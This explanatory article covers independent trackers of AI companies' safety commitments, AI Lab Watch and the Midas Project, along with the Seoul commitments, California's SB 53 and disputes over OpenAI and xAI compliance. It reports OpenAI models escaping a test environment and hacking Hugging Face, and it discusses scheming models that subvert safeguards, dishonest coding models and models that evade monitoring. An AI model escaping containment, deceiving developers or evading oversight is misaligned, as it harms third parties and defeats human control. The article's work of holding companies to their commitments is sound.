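# AI Lab Watch, the Midas Project and other independent trackers of AI companies' safety commitments

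## What AI companies have promised, and who keeps track

Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other companies that build the most capable AI models have made public promises about how they will assess and reduce the risks of those models. These safety commitments were voluntary at first, and a few individuals and small nonprofits took it on themselves to record what the companies said and did. These trackers use public information, mostly policy documents and the reports that companies publish with new models. The two best known are AI Lab Watch, a website where the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman scored companies from April 2024 to September 2025, and the Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit that Tyler Johnston founded in 2024.

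Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. A tracker who finds that a company has departed from its policy may therefore have found a violation of the law, depending on which document the company departed from and on the exact wording.

### What a safety framework contains

Companies set out most of these promises in a safety framework, a published policy that names levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes an example about biological weapons from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it could help cause severe harm. If the model can give a novice meaningful help in creating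 a known biological threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, it has reached the "High" level, and OpenAI may not release it without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the next level, "Critical", the model could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

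OpenAI itself judges whether a safeguard is sufficient and whether its testing was thorough enough to show that a model had reached the level requiring one. Outsiders can often check whether the company announced a safeguard, but these two judgments are much harder to check.

### From the White House to Seoul

The first joint promises were looser and did not commit companies to hold back a model at any particular test result. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). The companies promised new security testing and protection for their model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model. They also promised a watermarking process for AI-generated audio and images, and reports on what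 their systems can and cannot do, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023).

The frameworks introduced that link between result and consequence. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Several were based outside the United States, including Mistral AI, Samsung, the Emirati company G42 and China's Zhipu.

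Each signatory was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, which the UK government said would take place in early 2025. The full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets fairly demanding requirements for these frameworks. Companies would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how they would stay below them. If no mitigation could keep them below a threshold, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories also accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, which is roughly what a tracker needs to do.

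Under the same text, the companies' approaches "may evolve", provided the companies publish the changes and their reasons. They may also withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. So a company can arguably weaken its framework and still keep this part of its Seoul promise, as long as it publishes the change and explains why. Making the same change silently breaks the promise, though the text contains no penalties.

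Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. By December 2025, METR counted twelve with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Drawing on the Midas Project's records, Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI published a draft made up largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version in August, six months late.

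Publishing a framework does not by itself fulfil the Seoul promise. METR broke the twelve policies down into common elements and found that all twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight, and a procedure for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Only nine include capability thresholds, the "if" of the if-then rule; by METR's reckoning, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have none. Eight set conditions for halting development, and seven describe how evaluators will draw out a model's full abilities. Otherwise, a test can be reassuring only because it missed some of those abilities. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still concluded that company frameworks "have weak teeth".

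### What SB 53 changed

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) sets out. This fits a pattern that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes, in which the most ambitious state bills failed and those that mirrored existing industry practice became law.

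The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

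The framework has to cover ten topics, among them:

- capability thresholds and the safeguards that follow from them
- outside assessment
- the security of unreleased model weights
- risks from the company's own internal use of its models

With each new model, the company must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this in the system card, the report on tests and safeguards that companies usually publish with a model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

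The law leaves nearly all the content of the framework to the company. The company must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the law doesn't specify any capability levels, tests or safeguards, or set a minimum for outside assessment. The company may rewrite the framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Johnston, whom Fortune (2026) quoted accusing OpenAI of a violation, described the duty as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the same design more positively in *Trust but Verify*. In their account, companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them devise their own practices and makes them disclose evidence, which government can then check and use for later rules.

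A company also has some choice over which of its promises become binding. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document and published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53. Gallagher calls the framework much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. She is close to the Midas Project and hardly neutral, but the legal point does not depend on her reading of Anthropic's motives. The law requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under that law, and may not cover a stronger promise made elsewhere.

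The commitments in that document, though, are now legally binding, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for staff at AI companies. Suppose a company's SB 53 framework contains the biological-weapons rule described above, and the company releases a model at the "High" level without the safeguards. Before 2026 the company risked embarrassment, but now the release is a violation even if nobody is harmed. The company can commit a further violation by making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

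The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, so a tracker can only publish its evidence or send it to the Attorney General. A documented departure from a framework remains an alleged breach until the state sues and wins.

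In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, a critical safety incident must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, unless a model deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI itself disclosed the hack. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

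Trackers would not necessarily learn of an incident even if a company had to report it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and the state will publish only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. In autumn 2026 California also enacted AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a state-recognized system of AI auditing that includes independent verification organizations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Professional auditors may eventually do some of what trackers do now, with access that trackers lack.

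### Scoring, logging and accusing

People tend to speak of "tracking" as one activity, but it covers at least three, and they need different evidence.

A scorecard rates companies against the tracker's own idea of what a responsible company would do. The tracker needs a list of criteria, a weight for each, and public evidence of each company's conduct. The score doesn't depend on what a company promised, so a company can keep every promise and score badly, or break one and score well. The weights are a matter of opinion, and companies lose points for what they don't disclose, so one with excellent security that publishes nothing about it looks the same as one with none. Stein-Perlman himself wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw his scorecard mostly as a collection of information.

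Logging changes to policy texts takes less judgment and more patience. The evidence is two dated copies of the same document. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4, including four from February to May 2026. A tracker has to compare each version with the last and decide whether a reworded clause is weaker or just clearer. It can mistake an innocent edit for backsliding (the weakening, dropping or breaking of an earlier commitment) or miss a real case. It can also miss a quiet edit that the company reverses before anyone saves a copy. A log of policy texts doesn't show whether a company follows them, since it can ignore a rule for years without changing the wording.

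To allege that a company broke its own rule, a tracker needs the version in force at the time, a rule clear enough to break, proof that the triggering condition occurred, and some sign that the required step did not follow. Much of this information is internal to the company, so the tracker may mistake an unpublished safeguard for a missing one. It may also read a vague sentence more strictly than its drafters meant it. When the Midas Project made its best-known accusation, over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model, OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous.

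Employees could often establish the facts. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing these risks when they report dangers or violations to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but not when they report them to trackers.

### The two main trackers

AI Lab Watch was a scorecard that evaluated AI companies against actions Stein-Perlman thought they should take. He launched it on 30 April 2024 with *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), which described the project as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". He later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch. In September 2025 he posted a notice that he was no longer maintaining the site, though he might return to it or hand it to someone else.

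The Midas Project logs policy changes and makes accusations, but it started as a campaign group. *Announcing The Midas Project* (Johnston, 2024) introduced it on 13 June 2024 as an organization that would use public advocacy to push companies toward stronger self-governance. Its first target was Cognition, a startup building autonomous coding agents, which had told the public almost nothing about how it would evaluate risks. Within months, the Midas Project launched a platform for monitoring changes in companies' safety policies. Its current tracker is called Watchtower.

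AI Lab Watch could fairly be called volunteer-built at its launch, but the term fits the Midas Project less well. Volunteers helped, but according to a funding appeal from late 2024, the Midas Project already had a salaried director, Johnston, as its only full-time employee, and had just obtained nonprofit status. It had spent less than $25,000 since that summer, and its largest institutional grant was $31,000. Johnston wrote that some institutional funders found such adversarial work hard to support. The Midas Project does not accept direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, or from their leaders.

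## AI Lab Watch: scoring companies against one researcher's criteria

Stein-Perlman built AI Lab Watch to draw attention to how AI companies handle extreme risks. A few weeks before the launch, he realized it wasn't on track to get much attention. He put it online anyway, calling it a beta, largely to find out whether it was worth continuing. He said feedback would determine whether he kept spending most of his time on it or mostly dropped it, and he hoped an institution would adopt the project.

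His basic method, turning public information about each company's actions into percentages, stayed the same throughout the project. Many early readers liked having the facts in one place. One supporter said that people worried about AI risk often favored Anthropic but could not explain how it differed from OpenAI, and hoped the site would give them a firmer basis for comparison.

### Hendrycks's objections

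The most detailed criticism came from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. The site claimed to cover extreme risks in general, but Hendrycks thought its criteria were mostly about rogue AI, meaning systems that escape human control. They gave biological weapons less weight than scheming, in which a model hides its real aims to get around its developers' safety measures. He wanted the site to declare that perspective.

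He also found that the site counted some research up to three times. A company with staff working on scalable oversight (methods for supervising models on tasks that people find hard to judge) could earn points in the categories for training, scalable alignment and the company's alignment program, even if it did not use those methods on the models it released. Meta got almost no credit for dozens of papers that it described as alignment research. Hendrycks himself regarded such papers as general capabilities work, but he wanted the site to explain where it drew the line.

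Companies could earn points for voluntary commitments too, but Hendrycks thought these were too easy to break to deserve much credit. Another critic, who had advised on the project, argued that many safeguards aren't worth adding while models are weak, so a company with a credible plan to add them later should not lose points for lacking them now. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was a flaw in the scoring, though he didn't think fixing it would change any company's score. It is hard to satisfy both critics, because a plan or a promise may be the only thing an outsider can score when a safeguard is not yet necessary.

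The security scores seemed backward to Hendrycks because they put young companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of large technology companies with long experience protecting their systems. Stein-Perlman also had the impression that Google's security was better, but he couldn't find objective criteria, based on public information, that would reflect this.

Finally, the deployment category seemed to penalize companies for releasing model weights openly. A company could in principle release weights and keep its points if it had a good policy for assessing the risk, but the category also required measures such as checking customers' identities, which a company can't enforce once anyone can download the model. Hendrycks concluded that the site was too quirky to generate social pressure. Stein-Perlman disputed some of his facts but called the feedback very helpful.

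### The rebuilt scorecard

On 26 May 2025, Stein-Perlman published the new version, which had seven categories. The scores below are the ones AI Lab Watch displayed for the three leading companies as of 13 July 2025.

| Category | What companies should do | Weight | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Test whether models have dangerous capabilities | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
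| Scheming risk prevention | Prepare for models that fake good behavior and subvert safeguards | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | Do and publish safety research, and help outside researchers | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Misuse prevention | Prepare to block catastrophic misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Prep for extreme security | Prepare to protect weights and code from the most capable attackers | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
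| Risk info sharing | Share information on incidents, risks and capabilities | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | Plan for dangerous capabilities appearing soon | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| **Overall** | | 100% | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** |

Meta followed with 5%, xAI and Microsoft with 3% each, and DeepSeek with 1%.

The overall score is a weighted average. For Anthropic, the sum is:

0.27 × 44 + 0.21 × 3 + 0.14 × 68 + 0.12 × 12 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.08 × 35 + 0.06 × 14 = 27.47

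The same calculation gives 21.03 for DeepMind and 17.40 for OpenAI.

Each weight reflects Stein-Perlman's judgment of how much the category currently matters for safety and how much the criteria can reveal about it. A low weight can therefore mean that he thought a topic unimportant or that he thought outsiders could see too little of it. AI Lab Watch described both the weights and the scores on particular criteria as "largely judgment calls".

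At the 2024 launch, a reader asked for a way to change the weights and see what happened, and Stein-Perlman offered to make a simple spreadsheet. Reweighting the July 2025 figures shows that the order of second and third place depends on which categories are counted. Equal weights leave the order unchanged, with Anthropic at 25.6, DeepMind at 20.1 and OpenAI at 15.4. Without the safety-research category, DeepMind's lead over OpenAI shrinks to about one point (15.3 against 14.2), and without the planning category as well, OpenAI moves ahead.

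Anthropic's first place holds up better, but it depends on counting what companies already do. If we count only scheming, extreme security and planning, and keep their relative weights, DeepMind scores 9.8, Anthropic 4.7 and OpenAI 1.1. Someone who cares mainly about preparation for much more powerful models could reasonably put DeepMind first.

Risk assessment and safety research account for 41% of the weight but supply roughly three quarters of each leading company's points. Scheming and extreme security make up a third of the weight but separate the three companies by less than two points, because all three score badly in both. These experiments change only the weights, but a different researcher might also have given different scores within each category.

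### What the new version fixed

The rebuild addressed several of Hendrycks's objections. A single research category replaced the overlapping ones, and Meta scored 28% in it, by far its best result. The misuse category covered only models offered through an API, which lets customers use a model on the company's servers. It also considered only preparations for when models could enable catastrophic harm, much as Hendrycks had wanted. The rebuild dropped the internal governance category, which he had criticized for ignoring ordinary controls such as a chief risk officer.

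Security is a more doubtful case. DeepMind now led Anthropic by 5% to 3%, but Microsoft scored zero despite its long experience running cloud services. Stein-Perlman had narrowed the question to whether companies were preparing for top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organizations. The question is sensible, but companies still get no credit for good everyday security. Easily broken promises probably earned less credit than before, because the scores for preparing against scheming and theft were tiny, but this can't be confirmed from the category totals.

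Stein-Perlman kept his focus on rogue AI, giving scheming 21% of the weight and misuse 12%. He said on the site that he was worried about powerful AI causing an existential catastrophe, so readers could at least see his perspective.

Hendrycks had also proposed scoring companies on how they treat legislation, but AI Lab Watch did not add this category. Stein-Perlman covered the subject separately in *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025). Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed California's SB 1047, while Anthropic was neutral on the final version. Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI opposed it. Scoring companies on lobbying would probably have widened Anthropic's lead. In the same post, Stein-Perlman wrote that SB 53 looked too weak to him to matter much, but that he considered it substantially good because experts he trusted were more optimistic, for reasons he didn't really understand.

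The ranking matched Stein-Perlman's own opinion of the companies. In a note in *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform*, he called Anthropic the best frontier AI lab on safety and listed improvements he wanted from it. The scorecard therefore can't independently confirm his view. The match doesn't prove bias, since he may have formed his opinion from the same evidence, and he often criticized Anthropic.

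### Whether to show the numbers

Stein-Perlman was uncomfortable with the percentages, which led to an argument under his announcement, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the website had so many numbers if its maker didn't feel great about them. Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute. He knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value.

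Oliver Habryka, who had helped design the site, defended the scores as a way to navigate it. He argued that they let readers go straight to the places where companies differed most or where the scores were unusually high or low, instead of facing a huge amount of prose.

Another commenter, Anders Lindström, liked the breakdown by company but thought it silly to derive a percentage from guesswork. He asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and nobody in the thread answered. A company with 100% would have met every criterion on a list that Stein-Perlman himself considered incomplete. The method doesn't imply that a company with 50% is half as dangerous as one with zero. Habryka's defense works for readers who click through to the evidence, but not for those who see only "Anthropic 27%, OpenAI 17%" in a headline.

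### Do the evaluation reports support the companies' conclusions?

Much of Stein-Perlman's work did not depend on scores. In 2024, for example, he pointed out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promised a public scorecard with a risk level for each category. When OpenAI released GPT-4o, it said only that no category was above "Medium". OpenAI later published a system card with the evaluation results and the promised scorecard, and he credited the company for doing so. Whether his complaints had any influence is unknown.

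Stein-Perlman published his broadest criticism, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, on 9 June 2025. At the time, companies argued that their models were safe because dangerous-capability evaluations had not shown severe dangers. That argument holds only if the company draws out the model's full abilities and explains why the resulting score is low enough to be reassuring. Stein-Perlman thought companies often did neither. He collected examples on a companion website, AI Safety Claims Analysis.

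OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its o3 model. The model did so well on one that OpenAI considered the test nearly saturated, and it matched or substantially beat human experts on the others. OpenAI still concluded that the model was close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but could not yet do so. That may have been right, since answering questions is easier than guiding a beginner through laboratory work. But OpenAI did not explain how it reached this conclusion from the scores, or which scores would have changed it.

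With Anthropic, the concern was that its tests may not have drawn out the model's abilities. On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, Anthropic measured 24% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 21% for its predecessor, but METR had earlier measured 51% for the predecessor. Anthropic wrote that differences in infrastructure meant the scores were not directly comparable, and Stein-Perlman acknowledged that he had not investigated how METR's reporting differed. But if weaker prompting or tools explained most of the gap, Anthropic's result was very weak evidence of what its new model could do.

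This effect can be large. Meta concluded from low scores on its own hacking tests that language models were unlikely to disrupt cybersecurity in their current state. When other researchers reran the tests and let the models reason step by step and use tools, the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined part of the problem more systematically in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They compared the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025, with STREAM, a checklist of what a report should disclose about chemical and biological tests. For most tests, two of the researchers judged each criterion independently before all three met to settle disagreements. They then invited the companies' safety teams to object.

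The reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly for at least one test, but no report met any of the other seven. Among those seven, no report specified concretely what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion, which was one of Stein-Perlman's main complaints, and none gave full details of how the company had drawn out the model's abilities.

Two of their examples show why such omissions matter. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini beat them on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the other three (on one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version, which makes the model look better by comparison). OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test where they had to pick a single correct answer. When the test's developer later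 asked both models to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, which showed progress that the easier format had hidden.

The study is good evidence, independent of Stein-Perlman's judgment, that the reports lacked information a reader would need. It doesn't show that the models were dangerous or that the companies' conclusions were false. Reed and colleagues excluded red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior, and experiments on how much a model helps people. They noted that Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests and that a company may have defensible reasons for weighing its evidence as a whole. Their overall impression was that reports had become more detailed over time.

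In an August 2025 newsletter post listed in Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman distinguished two ways a company can argue that a system is safe: by showing that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, or by showing that it is safe even if it has them. Companies had relied on the first argument until about three months earlier, but some were now relying on safeguards. To check the second argument, an outsider has to judge whether the safeguards work, and can't do that from a list of test scores.

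### xAI and Grok Code Fast 1

Stein-Perlman called xAI's August 2025 framework "dreadful". In September he reported that xAI had already broken it by releasing Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that failed the framework's honesty threshold. The Midas Project reached the same conclusion. After Governor Newsom signed SB 53, The Information reported that company documents showed the violation. Stein-Perlman told the outlet that xAI was breaking its policy and "trying to do so quietly".

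This accusation is easier to check than most because it rests on what the company wrote, not on guesses about its internal conduct. A coding model can mislead programmers about whether a program works or whether the model has run the tests, and they may not notice until later. One possible defense, that honesty matters less in a coding tool than in a general assistant that millions of people ask for advice, is therefore not very convincing. Even if the threshold was badly suited to coding models, xAI could have written an exception into its framework before the release.

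However, the breach is weak evidence that Grok Code Fast 1 was dangerous. Stein-Perlman thought the framework was so poor that, by his standards, complying with it would not have shown a model to be safe either. xAI also faced no legal penalty, because SB 53 was not yet in effect.

### The end of the project

Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch that same September, and his post on policy advocacy was one of the last things he wrote for it. He doesn't appear to have publicly explained why. By October he was writing about how political donations can affect people's careers, and he now describes his work as prioritization research for longtermist philanthropy, or working out where donors can do the most good for the long-term future. The scorecard therefore doesn't cover any models released in 2026 or the frameworks companies have since published to comply with SB 53.

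## The Midas Project: logging policy changes and alleging broken rules

AI Lab Watch stopped before SB 53 took effect, but the Midas Project continued and has used the law to allege that companies acted illegally by breaking their promises. It has run two trackers. The Seoul Tracker graded companies on what they promised at the 2024 summit, and Watchtower logs policy changes and alleged violations as they occur.

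### The Seoul Tracker

The Seoul signatories had until 10 February 2025, when the summit in France opened, to publish their safety frameworks. The Midas Project then issued a report card for the 16 original signatories. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F, according to a press release from The Midas Project (2025). Ten of the 16, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise.

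The tracker assessed five components of that promise, according to the Midas Project's home page. If ten companies fell short on at least one component, the other six presumably met all five, yet no company scored above a B-. The grades also reflected how good the policies were, so readers can't tell from a letter grade whether a company broke its promise or kept it with a weak policy. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague at every company, though it gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic credit for addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers. The tracker's creator called the grades one opinionated take and advised readers not to take them too seriously.

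### Watchtower and the deleted web page

Watchtower covers both changes to safety policies and violations of them, without grading the companies. Gallagher sorts its recent cases by whether the company evaded its rules, ignored them or changed them. The method seems to be mostly comparing a company's new system card or web page with its earlier promises, and sometimes asking the company to comment. On its home page, the Midas Project says that when it finds backsliding, it documents the problem and mobilizes employees, customers and allied groups until the company acts. The description doesn't include a standard of proof for calling something a violation, or a procedure for correcting a mistaken entry.

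In March 2025, the Midas Project reported on X that Anthropic had deleted several of its 2023 White House commitments from its transparency page. The deleted commitments included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that this was not "a change in substance" and that the company was working on a fix. Anthropic later said it remained committed to the promises and would show on the page where its work matched them, according to All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*.

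The Midas Project was right about the deletion, and Anthropic did not deny it. But a company can remove a promise from a web page without withdrawing it, and many readers would have assumed that Anthropic had withdrawn this one. The report led Anthropic to reaffirm the promises publicly, which has some value when a voluntary commitment exists only as a public statement. Anthropic now offers archived versions of the page for each half-year since January 2025, so outsiders can check such claims more easily.

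### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within days, the Midas Project accused the company of skipping safeguards the rating required.

The rule is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that describes a capability, the harm that could follow and the safeguards for each risk area and level. At the High level for cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment if it uses the model internally on a large scale. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend, and might sabotage research or hide its abilities. OpenAI doesn't mention autonomy in the list of safeguards, but in the column on harm it warns that a model able to bypass monitoring could undermine the company's control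 of every other risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack in many steps without human direction.

OpenAI wrote in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" this wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy.

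The two sides largely agree on what safeguards OpenAI had. The company monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. The accusation therefore depends on whether the rule applied.

The Midas Project has the better case on the wording. The list of safeguards required for a High rating contains no exception for models without autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, because the safeguards address a danger that the table links to autonomy. But OpenAI announced this reading in the system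 card of the model that benefited from it, instead of amending the framework first.

Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the company needed good grounds for thinking that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and it admitted that it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on the judgment of its own experts. The other evidence in the system card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, up from 53% for the previous Codex model, which OpenAI took as a sign of better "long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing center saw the model make progress on hard hacking tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a test by the security company Irregular.

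OpenAI also handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model's hacking ability was High, but applied that rating as a precaution because it couldn't rule this out. It couldn't reliably rule out long-range autonomy either, but resolved that uncertainty in its own favor.

OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The California Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Fortune, which published Nolan's article, later changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim.

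### The "Critical" threshold

After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Johnston thought that on "a plain reading" the models had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*). He noted that they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-day exploits, which are attacks on previously unknown flaws. OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified strong enough safeguards.

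Johnston also saw a problem with his argument. To be Critical, a model must be able to develop zero-day exploits "of all severity levels", and this hack may not have involved the most serious kinds, such as those that give an attacker deep control of an operating system. The model must also be able to do this in "many" well-defended critical systems, which a single hack doesn't establish.

These doubts apply to only half of the definition, though. A model is also Critical if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target. This test depends on whether the strategy was new and the target well defended, not on how severe the individual flaws were. OpenAI was much better placed than outsiders to judge whether the strategy was new, but it did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical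 report after a review.

Johnston had a stronger argument about the safeguards disputed in February. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6, one of the models involved in the hack, High for cybersecurity, and the models had reportedly operated on their own for days. They seemed to meet even OpenAI's narrower condition for misalignment safeguards, and Johnston asked where those safeguards were. The hack makes it hard for OpenAI to defend newer models the way it defended GPT-5.3-Codex, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy five months earlier.

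Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, after its next model, Astra, came close to the Critical threshold. OpenAI had also introduced new monitoring, with a computing overhead of about 20%. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI could continue developing such a model only if it had first specified safeguards that met the Critical standard.

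### Three system cards without risk tiers

The Midas Project's next accusation, in September 2026, relied on a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May to meet SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 when it released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the rule allegedly broken as a commitment to give each new model a risk tier, from one to three, in four categories. None of the three system cards mentions the tiers.

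The rule itself is weaker than this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". OpenAI undertakes to publish details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting", but it doesn't specifically promise to publish the tiers. Forlini also writes that each tier comes with its own safeguards, but the framework doesn't list safeguards by tier. It commits OpenAI only to "appropriate" measures that keep the risk acceptable, so it contains far fewer promises that a tracker could catch the company breaking than the Preparedness Framework's table does.

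The strength of the accusation varies by category:

| Category | Tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework | Closest match in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Three | Tier 2 is close to High, Tier 3 to Critical |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three | Tier 2 matches High and Tier 3 matches Critical for biological and chemical threats |
| Harmful manipulation | None defined | None |
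| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Partial: AI self-improvement |

For cyber offense and biological weapons, OpenAI has left out little more than the tier label. The thresholds for Tiers 2 and 3 repeat those for High and Critical almost word for word, so a reader who knows that Astra is Critical for cybersecurity can infer that it is in Tier 3. OpenAI hasn't defined tiers for harmful manipulation, so it could not have assigned one.

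Loss of control is the serious omission. OpenAI says in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and the ratings under the Preparedness Framework don't replace those estimates. One criterion for Tier 2 is that a model can reliably evade detection, even when its developers monitor its written reasoning. After the July hack, people would reasonably want to know whether OpenAI thought its newest model could do that.

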